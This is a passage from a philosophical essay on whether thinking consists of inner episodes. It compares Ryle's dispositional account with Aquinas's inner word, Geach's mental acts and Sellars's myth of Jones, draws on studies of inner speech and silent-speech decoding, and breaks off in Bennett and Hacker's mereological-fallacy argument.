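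The wall example is a good argument against any theory in which I only supply material to something else that thinks. It does not show that talk of a thinking part makes no sense, which is what some modern philosophers say about talk of thinking brains. Aquinas's own solution is that the intellect is a power of my soul, and my soul is the form of this particular human being, so the intellect's activity is mine. Someone who doubts that a form can have a power without a bodily organ will reject this solution but can still accept his objection to Averroes.

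### The eye and the hand

Aquinas had his own reason to call the soul a thinker. He believed that the human soul subsists, or exists in its own right, and Augros explains that he inferred from this that it is immortal. In the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 75, article 2), he considers an objection based on the remark about weaving. The objection is that whatever subsists must act, whereas the soul, according to Aristotle, no more understands than it weaves.

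Aquinas gives two replies. The first is that Aristotle was speaking for people who thought that understanding is a kind of motion, not for himself. The second accepts the remark and explains that, because eyes and hands are parts of a human being, we credit their activities to the whole and say that a person sees with the eye and feels with the hand. We may say that the soul understands, just as we say that the eye sees, but it is more correct to say that the human being understands through the soul.

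Ryle rejected both "my mind knows" and "my eyes see". Aquinas is more willing to accept such wording because he thinks the soul really is a part that acts. He contrasts it with the heat of a hot object, since the object warms things by its heat, but strictly speaking the heat does not warm anything. If the soul were only a set of capacities, as Sorabji takes it to be in much of Aristotle's *On the Soul*, it would be more like the heat than the eye.

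Aquinas still held that one soul is responsible for both a person's mental and physical properties. Timothy Pawl quotes the philosopher Dean Zimmerman's contrast between Aquinas and dualists such as Richard Swinburne, who assign the mental properties to the soul and the physical properties to the body. Aquinas's view is hardest to defend for the period after death, because he held that a soul separated from its body still understands, and also that "my soul is not I". Something other than a human being thinks then, so his preference for saying that the whole human being thinks is safest as a claim about the living.

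### The word of the heart

Aquinas also thought that when people understand something, they form a conception of it within themselves, which he called the inner word or the word of the heart. This conception, which speech expresses, may be a definition, such as that of a stone, or a complete proposition, such as that the stone is heavy.

In *De veritate* (*On Truth*), Aquinas distinguishes this word, the word of the heart, from silent talking. A speaker first has the word of the heart, then imagines the sounds, then utters them, much as a craftsman has a purpose, then a model, then the finished object. The word of the heart is not in Latin or any other language. Ryle readily admitted that people talk to themselves, but his admission covers only the imagined sounds. Both silent and spoken sentences express the word of the heart, so it is a much better source than silent talking for philosophers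 who believe in inner episodes of thought.

The inner word is also an episode. Aquinas held that it exists only while a person is actually thinking, whereas people keep their knowledge even when they are not using it. He could therefore agree with Ryle that a sleeping geometer knows geometry and still insist that something new happens when she wakes and works through a proof.

Aquinas gives less reason to believe in this inner event than a modern reader would want. In the *Summa* he introduces it while explaining how the Word proceeds from God in the doctrine of the Trinity, so describing human psychology was not his only aim. His philosophical reason is that a spoken word stands for a thing through what the speaker understands. That is plausible, but a fluent speaker may use the word "stone" repeatedly, and understand it, without a new inner event each time. Geach's account of judgement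 and Sellars's theory of thoughts take up parts of this tradition, and Sellars called one kind of representational system "Aristotelian".

Someone can believe in inner words without believing in an inner thinker. Aquinas holds that a living human being forms the inner word by means of the intellect, and that the same human being then says it aloud.

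## The silent thinker: what happens when someone thinks without speaking

A woman sits on a park bench with her eyes closed, multiplying 17 by 6. After half a minute of silence, she says "102". An audience could watch the skill of Ryle's clown, but nobody in the park can watch this woman calculate. Her calculation also looks more like an event than a disposition, because it has a beginning, stages and an end, and a barking dog could interrupt it. Aquinas would say she is forming inner words. Ryle needed a different description, and he offered one in 1949 and a more careful one in 1968.

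### Arithmetic without a pencil

Ryle first answers that silent arithmetic is ordinary arithmetic done in private. He describes a boy who says the numbers to himself instead of writing them down or reciting them. The boy would have been thinking just as much if he had used paper, so thinking doesn't have to be private.

Inner speech isn't sufficient for thinking either, since people can babble or repeat a jingle in their heads as easily as aloud. Two boys may give the same right answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote with his mind on cricket and the other by working it out. Ryle concludes that whether someone is thinking and whether they are doing it silently are separate questions.

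Ryle believes silence has misled philosophers since Plato, who described thinking as the soul's conversation with itself. Children chatter aloud before they learn to chatter silently to themselves, and they read aloud before they read silently. (Ryle adds that nobody read silently until the Middle Ages, which is wrong, since Augustine describes Bishop Ambrose doing it in the fourth century.) Keeping our thoughts to ourselves is therefore a trick we learn, and silence is only one way to do it. A deaf person who signs might hide his thoughts by signing behind his back. If someone peeped, the signer would lose his privacy, but he would still have been thinking.

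This is a good argument against the idea that thought is private by nature, but it helps less with the woman on the bench. The boy with the pencil writes numerals and the signer moves his hands, so each is doing something thoughtfully, but the woman isn't writing or moving. Ryle thinks that people like her imagine saying and hearing the numbers, so his first answer is only as good as his account of imagining.

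### What "in my head" means

Ryle thinks that people are using a metaphor when they say they do sums "in their heads", not reporting where the thinking happens. When someone has a tune running in his head, nobody supposes that a surgeon could find a little orchestra inside his skull. The phrase doesn't seem to come from knowledge of the brain either, since people never talk of solving an anagram "in their brains", and a sum done on paper can tax the brain without being done "in the head".

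Ryle's own explanation starts with noises that really are in the head, such as coughing and chewing, which a doctor could hear through a stethoscope. We also hear our own voices partly through our heads. When we vividly imagine speaking or humming, we borrow the phrase "in the head" from these real sounds. We extend the phrase to imagined sights because closing our eyes shuts out a real view but not an imagined one, so the imagined one seems to be on the near side of the eyelids.

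Ryle admits that he may have the history of the phrase wrong, but his argument depends on a different claim, that an imagined noise is not a faint or hidden noise. A boy who yells with his ears stopped can half-deafen himself, but imagining his numbers in a very shrill voice does not hurt his ears. Ryle treats mental pictures the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks that a man who pictures his old nursery resembles somebody who is looking at the nursery, and is not looking at something that resembles it.

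### Perky's banana

The philosopher Susan Haack challenged this account in a filmed debate with Ryle, using an experiment that Cheves Perky published in 1910. Perky asked people to look at a pane of ground glass and imagine an object on it, such as a banana. Without telling them, she had a very faint coloured picture of the object projected onto the glass from behind. The participants described the picture as if it were something they were imagining. Some were surprised that the banana stood on end when they had been thinking of one lying flat.

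If people can mistake a real picture for a mental one, they presumably expected to see some kind of picture in both cases. Dillard (2025) writes in *Oxford Ordinary Language Philosophy, Wittgenstein and the Concept of Mind* that Ryle more or less conceded Haack's objection.

Dillard points out that Perky's participants described what they were doing in different ways and made different assumptions about what counts as "really" visualising something. Their reports therefore don't support the claim that everyone who imagines something inspects the same special kind of inner object.

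Dillard is right about that claim, because a faint picture can pass for an imagined banana even if imagining a banana involves no picture, just as a wax apple can pass for an apple without containing any apple. But the experiment shows that imagining can be enough like seeing for people to confuse them. Ryle can accept this, because he already compares the man picturing his nursery to a spectator. He doesn't explain why the likeness is so close, though, and a psychologist who suggests that seeing and imagining use some of the same mechanisms has at least begun to explain it.

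### Winks, twitches and treaties

Ryle was unhappy with how little *The Concept of Mind* said about people who sit and think. In *Ryle remembered*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Bernard Williams agreed that the book gave no account of silent reflection and thought it left little room for one. In a series of later papers, Ryle kept returning to *Le Penseur*, Rodin's statue of a seated man with his chin on his hand, and asked what the man is doing.

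Ryle approached the question through a simpler case, which the anthropologist Geertz later made famous in *Thick Description*. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because he has a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. As with the clown and the clumsy man, a camera would record the same movement in both cases. But the winker is deliberately sending his friend a message in a code they share, and he hopes nobody else will notice.

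Here too, Ryle sees one act, not a movement plus an inner act of signalling. Where people have such a code, contracting your eyelid on purpose *is* winking. Similarly, a statesman who signs a peace treaty ends a war by writing his surname, not by doing something further.

Ryle called a description like "he is contracting his eyelid" thin, and one like "he is winking at his friend" thick. In his 1968 lecture *The Thinking of Thoughts*, he applied the distinction to *Le Penseur*. It also fits the woman on the bench:

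1. On the thinnest description, she is saying number words to herself: "sixty", "forty-two", "a hundred and two".
2. Someone who was silently rehearsing a list of bus routes might say exactly the same words to himself.
3. The difference is that she says them in order to find out what 17 times 6 is. She says "sixty" because it is ten sixes, and she would go back if she noticed that she had used the wrong number.
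4. Saying the words for this purpose, and with this readiness to correct them, is calculating. She doesn't need to perform a second act alongside it.

Ryle thought that this avoided two mistakes. A behaviourist, whom he called a Reductionist, says thinking is only the muttering, while a Cartesian, or Duplicationist, says it is the muttering plus something else. Neither can explain what it is to mutter *experimentally*, because an experiment differs from other activities in what the experimenter is trying to find out, and trying to find something out need not involve an additional activity.

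The experimental purpose also distinguishes someone looking for a proof from a teacher who already has one. *Thinking and Self-Teaching* (Ryle, 1971) compares the thinker to someone trying out tracks that may not exist. A teacher can lead pupils along a known route, but *Le Penseur* has no guide and is finding out whether a path of his own making leads anywhere.

On Ryle's account, thinking needn't involve words. An architect can think out a plan by moving toy bricks, and Mozart's thinking ended in something people could play rather than assert. Ryle therefore rejected the question of what thinking consists of, as he would reject the same question about working, since a farmer and an accountant may both be working hard without making any of the same movements. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, he compares thinking to fencing and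 skating, which people can do well or badly.

This is much better than the 1949 answer because it explains the difference between calculating and babbling instead of just insisting on it. Williams was still unimpressed. Among other things, he objected to Ryle's surprising claim that it makes no sense to say that somebody thinks in English, or in words at all. Ryle argued that an orator choosing words for a speech thinks *about* those words, not *in* them. Williams replied that the orator might think about them in other words.

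Another difficulty is that the adverb "experimentally" needs a verb to modify. The winker contracts his eyelid and the statesman moves his pen, so we can say what each of them does on the thinnest description. If a person could think without muttering, picturing or moving anything, it would be hard to say what she was doing experimentally. Ryle saw some of this problem and wanted to count deliberately not doing something as part of mental life, but he never finished the project. *A Peg for Some Thoughts* recalls a radio conversation from the winter of 1970–71 in which the broadcaster Bryan Magee asked him whether a book on thinking was coming. Ryle answered that he had collected various items, among them a hat, a cap, a mackintosh and a scarf. He was still planning the book when he died in 1976.

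### Geach: saying in one's heart

Geach's *Mental Acts* (1957) appeared before most of Ryle's papers on *Le Penseur* but contains a direct alternative to them. Geach held that judging is an act a person performs at a particular time, and he denied that reports of such acts are disguised statements about what the person would do.

In one of his arguments, Geach compares people to magnets. A physicist would be impatient if told to be content with saying that a magnetised piece of iron would attract iron filings and an ordinary piece would not, without looking for any actual difference between them. Geach thinks we should be equally impatient with a philosopher who tells us not to look for an actual difference between two people who would act differently.

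The comparison supports less than Geach needs. What distinguishes the magnet is how its parts are lined up, which is a lasting state and not an act. By the same reasoning, there should be some actual difference between a person who believes that the ice is thin and one who doesn't, but it could be a difference in their nerve cells. (Geach also argued that lists of what a believer would do are circular, because they must mention what the believer wants.)

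The case for inner episodes is stronger with thoughts that occur at a particular time. Someone might realise at ten past four that the oven is on. Ryle could say that this is the moment when new dispositions begin, such as a readiness to turn round and drive home. That would make the realisation an event without making it an inner act. But people also have thoughts they have had many times before. It may cross your mind on a train that Paris is in France, which you have believed since you were a child. You don't seem to acquire any new disposition, yet something has happened.

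Geach explains silent thought by analogy with speech. He takes up the biblical phrase about the fool who "said in his heart" that there is no God, and holds that to judge that the ice is thin is to say something in one's heart to the effect that the ice is thin. Like a statement, a judgement can be true or false and can contradict what someone else has said or judged, and we can report either in a clause beginning with "that". But judging makes no sound and need not involve imagining any. Geach also held that all the parts of a judgement must be present together, whereas a spoken sentence comes out one word at a time.

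Sellars also modelled thoughts on speech, but he treated them as things people first posited to explain behaviour, whereas Geach was describing a concept he thought we already have.

The analogy explains the content of a judgement much more clearly than it explains the act. Geach can say that judging in your heart that the ice is thin is like saying so aloud, but without the voice, the words or the order in time. However, those are most of the things that make saying something aloud an act. Dillard makes a related objection. Geach treats inner assertions as *basic* acts, meaning roughly that a person does not perform them by doing something else. Ending a war is not basic in this sense, because a statesman does it by writing his name. Dillard finds the distinction between basic and non-basic acts too vague to support this claim.

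I would not call the objection fatal if it rested on vagueness alone, since plenty of useful distinctions are vague.

The vagueness hides the main disagreement between Ryle and Geach. Ryle holds that people always think *by* doing something else, such as muttering numbers or moving bricks, whereas Geach holds that people can judge without doing anything else.

Dillard prefers an idea from J. O. Urmson, one of Ryle's Oxford colleagues. When someone says "The train, I think, leaves at nine", the words "I think" signal how much the listener should rely on the claim about the train. They don't report anything inside the speaker. This explains the remark well, but not what happens when the thought about Paris crosses your mind and you say nothing.

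Ryle and Geach were also partly discussing different things. Sibley (1970) notes in *Ryle and thinking* that Ryle regularly separated pondering from thinking *that* something is the case, and that his later papers are mostly about pondering. When the woman on the bench ponders for half a minute and then judges that the answer is 102, Ryle's account suits the pondering and Geach's suits the judgment.

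### Thoughts without words

Whether people ever think without muttering or picturing anything is partly a question for psychologists. Russell Hurlburt gave people beepers that went off at random moments in their daily lives. Participants noted what they had been experiencing just before each beep, and he later interviewed them about it in detail. In *The Phenomena of Inner Experience* (2008), Heavey and Hurlburt used this method with thirty students. The students reported inner speech in about 26 per cent of the sampled moments. In about 22 per cent, they reported a definite thought that involved no words, images or other symbols, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking.

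One of his participants, Abigail, was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his truck. She said that she had been wondering exactly this, but that no words had gone through her mind and she had not pictured either vehicle.

If Abigail's report was accurate, it is a problem for Ryle, because she was wondering without doing anything else that we could describe thinly. It fits Geach's view better, although wondering is not yet judging. But she gave her report after the beep. She may have missed some faint words, or she may have been ready to say what she was wondering about and mistaken that readiness for the memory of a wordless thought. Hurlburt designed his interviews to discourage such guesses, but the interviews can't rule them out. The reports are decent evidence that thinking does not always *seem* like talking to the person thinking.

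People also differ in how much they silently talk to themselves. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and at judging whether words rhymed. The researchers found no link between reported inner speech and how well people switched between tasks, or how categories affected their perceptual judgements.

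So inner speech seems to be useful for remembering words and comparing their sounds, as a pencil is useful for long division. That fits Ryle's view that saying things to oneself is one way of thinking among several. The study doesn't show that anyone thinks without any inner speech, since the first group reported some, though little, and the researchers used a questionnaire to sort participants.

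### Reading silent words from the brain

Ryle joked that no surgeon could find the orchestra, but surgeons can now implant electrodes that pick up silent words. In *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz and colleagues worked with four people who had severe difficulty speaking because of illness or a stroke. The electrodes recorded from the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, including the movements of speech. When the participants imagined saying sentences, a computer turned the recordings into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got up to about 74 per cent of the words right. The activity was similar to that recorded when the same people tried to speak aloud, but weaker.

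These results make it very hard to deny that something happens when people talk to themselves silently. Ryle never denied it, and he might have welcomed the finding. He held that inner speech is merely conveniently private, whereas no instrument could ever reveal what happens in a Cartesian mind. Kunz and colleagues also tested a new way of keeping silent words private. The computer began decoding only after the participant had imagined an unusual password, which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time.

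But a participant who imagines a sentence because a researcher has displayed it on a screen need not be thinking the thought it expresses. The computer can decode the sentence anyway, just as it could presumably decode a jingle. Another task is closer to the case of the woman on the bench. Participants counted coloured shapes on a screen without being told to use inner speech, and the researchers could detect traces of number words as the count went up.

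Even there, the recording gives the number words, and someone could run through "one, two, three" while thinking about lunch. To tell whether a participant was counting, we would need to know whether her numbers kept pace with the shapes and whether she would have started again if she had noticed missing one.

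## Jones's theory: Sellars's case for thoughts as inner episodes

Geach held that judging is like saying something in one's heart, but a critic could still ask how anyone learned to talk about such hidden acts. Wilfrid Sellars answered in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) with a story about prehistoric people who describe one another much as Ryle described people and have no word for a thought. One of them, a genius called Jones, proposes that events rather like speech happen inside people, and he teaches his neighbours to report their own. If the story makes sense, thoughts can be inner episodes even though people learn to talk about them by watching what others say and do. In *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, Garfield (1989) calls the story the half-century's most influential piece of philosophical science fiction in the philosophy of mind.

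### The difficulty about private events

You usually know what you are thinking without watching yourself, whereas your friends must go by what you say and do, though they are often right. Sellars wanted to explain how one person could have this special access to an event that everyone else can also know about. Ryle had argued that the idea of such an event was a category mistake.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains why Sellars denied that people could learn the word "thought" by noticing their own thoughts and naming them. He believed that people cannot notice that something is a cow, or a thought, unless they already have the concept. A child can learn about cows because adults can point to them, but nobody can point to a thought. Sellars called the idea that having an experience is enough for knowing about it the "Myth of the Given".

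Sellars also doubted theories that do without inner episodes. If thoughts were just spoken sentences, people would think much less often than they do, and he did not believe imagined words could account for the rest. If thoughts were dispositions to behave intelligently, we would have to say what "intelligently" means, and he suspected we could not do that without mentioning thinking. Ryle can reply that he explains the clown's skill by the clown's readiness to notice and correct lapses. But noticing that a tall man has stood up in front of the children seems very close to having a thought about him, so Sellars's suspicion is reasonable.

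### What Jones does

The story in Sellars's lectures goes roughly as follows:

1. Jones's neighbours can describe public objects and what those objects would do in various circumstances. They can say that a pot would break if somebody dropped it, or that Dick would run if he saw a bear. Sellars calls this a Rylean language.
2. They can also say what people's words mean and whether they are true. For example, they can say that "Es regnet" means that it is raining. Sellars does not regard such a statement as shorthand for a description of what causes people to say "Es regnet" and what happens when they do.
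3. They learn to make rough theories, in which they explain what they can see by supposing that there are things they can't see.
4. Jones notices that people sometimes talk themselves through a task and sometimes do a similar task just as intelligently in silence. The Internet Encyclopedia has the example of someone changing a kitchen tap, who reads some of the instructions aloud and then works for a while without a word.
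5. Jones suggests that something like speech goes on inside people in both cases, and that talking aloud is the last stage of a process that begins with it. When a hungry woman says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, the inner episode causes her to eat, and her spoken words do not.
6. His neighbours learn to apply the theory to one another. Tom watches Dick and concludes that Dick is thinking that it will rain. Dick can use the same evidence about his own behaviour to reach the same conclusion.
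7. Jones then trains Dick. He applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour supports this, and he frowns when it does not. Eventually Dick can say what he is thinking, fairly reliably, without checking what he is doing.

By the end of the story, Dick has the special access to his own thoughts that made them seem puzzling. Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, restates the story as the conditional claim that if people with these abilities learned this theory and went through this training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. This claim could be true even if nobody like Jones ever lived.

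### The model and its limits

Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by supposing that it consists of tiny particles flying about and hitting the walls of its container. We can picture the particles as very small balls, but they aren't like balls in every respect. They have no paint on them, for example. Sellars says that scientists usually build a theory on a model of this kind, with a commentary on where the likeness stops.

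Jones models thoughts on speech. He carries over its meaning, so an inner episode can be about food or the weather, just as a remark can. In his commentary, he says that no hidden tongue wags when someone thinks and that thinking makes no sound, even an imagined one. Jones does not yet have the concept of a mental image.

According to Sellars, hearing imagined words in your head is no more the thinking itself than talking aloud is. Thoughts as Sellars understands them are therefore different from the silent words in Ryle's account of mental arithmetic. On his view, the computer that Kunz and colleagues used to decode silent sentences did not decode thoughts in Jones's sense.

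Jones does not define thoughts as behavior or as events in the nervous system. Sellars compares Jones's concept of a thought to concepts that chemists might have developed before anyone noticed electricity or magnetism. Later chemists could have found good reason to identify the things their predecessors had posited with electromagnetic ones. Similarly, later scientists might discover that the episodes Jones posited are events in the brain, although Jones has no idea of this.

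### How thoughts are "in" people

Sellars agrees with Ryle that it is a mistake to treat a disposition as a hidden event. Wood is inflammable even when it is nowhere near a fire, and it would be absurd to infer that it is secretly burning inside. But Sellars points out that it is legitimate to posit some unobserved events. The air in a quiet room seems still, yet its molecules are constantly moving and colliding. He says that thoughts are "in" people as collisions between molecules are "in" a gas, not as ghosts are in machines.

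The comparison has limits, since a gas consists of molecules but nobody supposes that a person consists of thoughts. Still, it shows how we can talk about hidden events without supposing that they happen in a second, immaterial thing. Jones's theory does not include immaterial minds, though Sellars allows that early people may have had good reasons to believe in them.

In Jones's theory, Dick himself thinks that it will rain, just as he says so aloud. The episode of thinking occurs inside him, as his digestion does. Because Jones models thinking on talking, his theory could easily suggest a little speaker in Dick's head whose remarks cause Dick to act, but it includes no such speaker.

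Ryle's regress is still a danger. If the hungry woman had to plan her inner utterance, she would need an earlier inner utterance to plan it with. Sellars can avoid this because he denies that speech is related to thought as a deliberate movement is to an intention. On his account, people don't generally finish a thought and then pick words to convey it. If the thought that there is food in front of her simply occurs to the woman and she says it aloud, she didn't have to plan anything first.

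### Learning the word and knowing the thing

Sellars accepts Ryle's point that people apply mental words to one another on the basis of behaviour. In his story, Tom must be able to tell what Dick is thinking before Jones can train Dick to report it, so people use mental words to describe others before they use them to report their own thoughts.

But the way people learn a word doesn't determine what sort of thing it stands for. Sellars says the concept of a thought is as public as the concept of a positron, a subatomic particle that physicists know about through its effects. A physicist who learns the word "positron" by studying tracks in a detector doesn't learn that positrons *are* tracks. Similarly, Tom learns to talk about Dick's thoughts by studying Dick's behaviour, but this doesn't make the thoughts a pattern in the behaviour. I think this is the best argument in the story, and it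 works against Ryle even if the rest is wrong.

The training is harder to understand. Sellars says that Dick can learn to report his thoughts without observing his own behaviour, but he does not say what Dick responds to instead. Triplett and deVries, in *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?* (2006), compare Dick to an astronomer who has learned to "just see" the moons of Jupiter without repeating Galileo's reasoning. But Dick has nothing like the astronomer's telescope. They admit that this stage of the story remains mysterious.

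Dick's thought may simply cause him to say "I am thinking that it will rain", much as it might cause him to say "It will rain". He would need no inner eye for this. But a Rylean could suggest that Dick has become ready to say that it will rain, and that Jones has taught him to announce this readiness with the longer sentence. Dick's reports would sound the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether he is reporting an episode or a disposition.

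### What Sellars says about belief

Jones's theory is about thoughts that occur at a particular time. Sellars treated belief differently, and in later work he described believing something, roughly, as having a settled disposition to think it when the question comes up. Dick believes all week that his cave is dry, but he has the thought only when somebody asks about it or a storm begins. This account helps explain why Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who argue that beliefs are stored representations, list Sellars among the dispositionalists.

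Sellars still differs from Ryle on what a belief is a disposition to do. For Ryle, believing that the ice is thin is partly a disposition to skate warily. For Sellars, it is mainly a disposition to have inner episodes, which help to explain the wary skating. His view is closer to the official doctrine, though he drops the immaterial mind and the claim that people can't be wrong about their own minds.

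Parsell, in *Sellars on thoughts and beliefs*, thinks Sellars combined Ryle with Wittgenstein in a way that lets reasons be causes. If the skater turns back because the ice is thin, her thought about the ice both justifies her turning back and helps cause it. This is attractive because someone can have a good reason to turn back but do so for another reason, such as being cold. The account has more trouble with Ryle's skater who keeps telling himself that the ice will hold while he stays near the edge. He has a settled disposition to think it will hold, yet he seems to have doubts.

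### Could such people exist?

Critics have questioned the story's first step. *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* divides them into those, such as Ausonio Marras, who think a community like Jones's is impossible, and those, such as Roderick Chisholm and Timm Triplett, who think it too unlikely to take seriously.

Triplett asks how the neighbours would understand pain before Jones. Sellars allows that they have sensations but denies that they have any concept of them. Suppose one of them puts a hand too near the fire and snatches it away, crying "Ouch!" Triplett thinks the neighbours would have to identify the pain with the sudden movement or the cry. He is baffled that anyone could make this mistake, because people who know what pain feels like understand why the hand moves.

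Willem deVries, who defends Sellars in the dialogue, replies that the hand begins to move before the pain registers, because the reflex takes a shorter path through the nerves. Triplett accepts this but says that pain often does make people act, and that some sensations, such as hunger, build up gradually. He is surely right, since a hungry man who walks for two hours to find food isn't acting on reflex, and it is hard to believe that he has no idea what is driving him.

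But this objection concerns sensations, which Jones explains with a separate theory modelled on physical objects instead of speech. Thoughts are much easier to overlook. The woman changing her tap may be so occupied with it that she doesn't notice she is thinking. Jones's neighbours could also cope fairly well with lying, though this might seem to require the concept of a hidden thought. They could notice that a man says the ice will hold but calls his own children away from it.

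How plausible Sellars's imagined community has to be depends on what he uses it to show. According to the reconstruction of his argument, a coherent story is enough to refute the claim that people could get the concept of a thought *only* by looking inwards. It is also enough to answer Ryle's charge that inner episodes are a category mistake. At the end of his lectures, though, Sellars suggests that Jones stands for humanity on its way out of the cave. If he means this as history, Triplett is entitled to ask for evidence.

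### Does Jones need inner episodes?

A follower of Ryle could accept Sellars's imagined community and still say that Jones was wrong to posit inner episodes, because explanations do not always name a hidden event. We can explain why a window broke by saying that it was brittle, and why the silent woman fits her tap so well by saying that she knows how and is paying attention.

Those explanations are sound, but they do little to explain timing. Suppose that halfway through the job, the woman puts down her spanner, goes to the cellar and turns off the water. She is a careful worker, so she was likely to do this at some point, but that doesn't explain why she did it then. Perhaps she saw a drip, which would be a public event. But if nothing in the kitchen changed, it is natural to suppose that something happened in her, and that it had just struck her that the water was still on.

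This gives Jones some evidence for an inner event, but not yet for one that resembles speech. A burst of activity in her nervous system could send her to the cellar without being true or false or about anything. Jones can add that she then tells her son not to use the upstairs tap, which makes sense if her inner state had the same content as the sentence "the water is still on". Ryle would answer that the trip and the warning both belong to one multi-track disposition. He could even agree that something in her nerves triggered it and still not call that a thought.

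He might also treat Jones's theory as a useful way of predicting people, who behave *as if* they spoke inwardly. Sellars opposed this attitude to theories in general. He thought that if a gas behaves as it does *because* it consists of molecules, it is a mistake to treat molecules as a mere calculating device. That seems right for gases, because the theory of molecules has passed many exact tests, but Jones's theory has passed none. Sellars describes it as the germ of a theory and stipulates in the story that it will succeed. So the story shows that thoughts could be inner episodes, but we would need evidence about actual people to show that they are.

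### Chisholm: where words get their meaning

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued with Sellars in letters that they published in 1957. Tsuchiya, in *Meaning and Intentionality*, notes that both men denied that anyone could translate talk about thinking into a pure description of behaviour. But Jones explains the meaning of thoughts by comparing them to speech, and Chisholm believed this was backwards. He held that speech has meaning only because people use it to express thoughts.

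Chisholm still defended this view in *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984), using the German word "Pferd" as an example. He says the word refers to horses in so far as people use it to express thoughts directed upon horses. This is easy to believe, because if the wind happened to scratch "Pferd" in the sand of an uninhabited island, the marks would hardly be about horses.

Marras (1973), in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, distinguishes the order of being from the order of conceiving. Thoughts come first in the order of being, because they cause people to speak meaningfully, but speech comes first in the order of conceiving, because we understand what it is for a thought to be about horses by comparing it with a remark about horses. On Sellars's account, we can say what a word means without mentioning thoughts, because to say that "Pferd" means horse is to say, roughly,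 that Germans use "Pferd" as English speakers use "horse".

The order in which people apply a concept can differ from the order of explanation. People applied the concept of mass to things like stones before they extended it to molecules, yet a stone has its mass because its molecules have theirs. So it is no objection to Jones's theory that he borrowed the idea of meaning from speech.

The same example also helps Chisholm. He could say that speech gets its meaning from thoughts as a stone gets its mass from molecules, whichever people described first. To rule this out, Sellars needs to explain how use gives words meaning without presupposing the users' thoughts. He thought that meaning comes from the rules people follow when they move from one sentence to another, or from seeing something to saying something. Gauker (2026) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves are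 or how to evaluate them. Gauker also objects that Sellars models thoughts only on speech that people address to themselves, and so neglects the basic case of one person telling another something. That seems a fair complaint about Jones, who studies people thinking out loud and pays no special attention to their conversations.

Chisholm's view remains tenable until somebody supplies the missing account. It would not help Ryle, though, because Chisholm believed in thoughts at least as firmly as Sellars did.

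### Animals that cannot speak

Sellars's emphasis on speech raises the question of whether animals without language can think. A cat that runs to the kitchen when it hears somebody opening a tin seems to expect food, though it has never learned to speak. Sellars returned to the subject in "Mental Events" (1981), one of his last papers, where he sketched a general account of how animals represent the world.

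As O'Shea explains, Sellars distinguished two kinds of representational system. An "Aristotelian" system has explicit counterparts of logical words such as "not", "if" and "all", while a "Humean" system, named after David Hume, does not. In a Humean system, a cat's representation of the sound of a tin being opened leads to a representation of food, because the two have often gone together. A person with an Aristotelian system can also represent the general claim that whenever someone opens a tin, there is food. She can then doubt it, deny it or remember a tin that contained paint. The cat may stop running to the kitchen after enough disappointments, but it cannot consider the general claim and reject it.

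A representation can also be much simpler than an English sentence. O'Shea illustrates this with Jumblese, an imaginary language in which the style of a name describes the thing it names. Suppose that italics mean red and capital letters mean triangular. Then an italic capital *A* means that the object called "a" is a red triangle, without separate words for "red" and "triangular". Many maps similarly use a larger dot for a larger town. An animal might therefore represent where its food is without having anything like the inner sentences that Fodor believed in.

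Jones modelled thoughts on speech, but a cat may have inner states that represent things and help cause its behaviour even though speech is a poor model for them. Sellars explained meaning by the rules for using words, and it isn't obvious how that explanation could apply to a cat. In *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, Akagi says that Sellars first offered his account for the meaning of language and tried to extend it to cognition only late in his career. Some critics fear that extending it to processes below the level of the whole thinker brings back a form of the Myth of the Given, but Akagi defends Sellars against them.

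The difficulty is clearer if we ask what would make a state in the cat's brain a *wrong* representation. Other speakers correct a child who calls a horse a cow, but nobody corrects a brain state. Sellars's best answer is probably that the cat hears someone open the paint, runs to the kitchen, finds an empty bowl, and in time changes its behaviour. In that sense the cat was mistaken about dinner, but Sellars needs a further argument to show that a part of its brain was mistaken too.

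## The brain that is said to believe: ascribing thought to parts of a person

Neuroscientists often write that the brain believes, infers or decides things. Some follow the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz and describe perceptions as conclusions that the brain draws by unconscious inference. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think such sentences are meaningless rather than false. On their view, a cat can be wrong about its dinner, but it makes no sense to say that part of its brain is right or wrong about anything.

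### The case against thinking brains

In section 281 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we can say only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind or is conscious. He then imagined the objection that a pot in a fairy tale can see and hear, and answered that the pot can also talk.

The British philosopher Anthony Kenny applied the remark to psychology in "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971). A homunculus is a little man, and the fallacy is to take words that normally apply to a whole animal and apply them to part of it. Suppose a scientist says that people see because their brains inspect an image that comes from the eyes. Inspecting an image is a kind of seeing, so the scientist has explained one case of seeing by another.

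Fodor's shoe-tying story suggests a way out, which is to divide the inspecting among parts with simpler jobs. But this does not answer Bennett and Hacker, whose objection is about meaning and does not depend on a regress. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they called the error the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, explain that they preferred this name because neuroscientists tended to dismiss the little man as childish and then go straight back to describing what brains think. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

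1. We learn words such as "believe" by learning what kinds of behaviour show that someone believes something, and this connection with behaviour is part of what the words mean.
2. So it makes sense to say that something believes only if it is the sort of thing that could show belief in its behaviour, though it need not be doing so now.
3. A little girl who thinks that the cat is under the sofa can toddle over, look underneath and seem puzzled when she finds no cat. A brain cannot do any of this, and neither can part of a brain.
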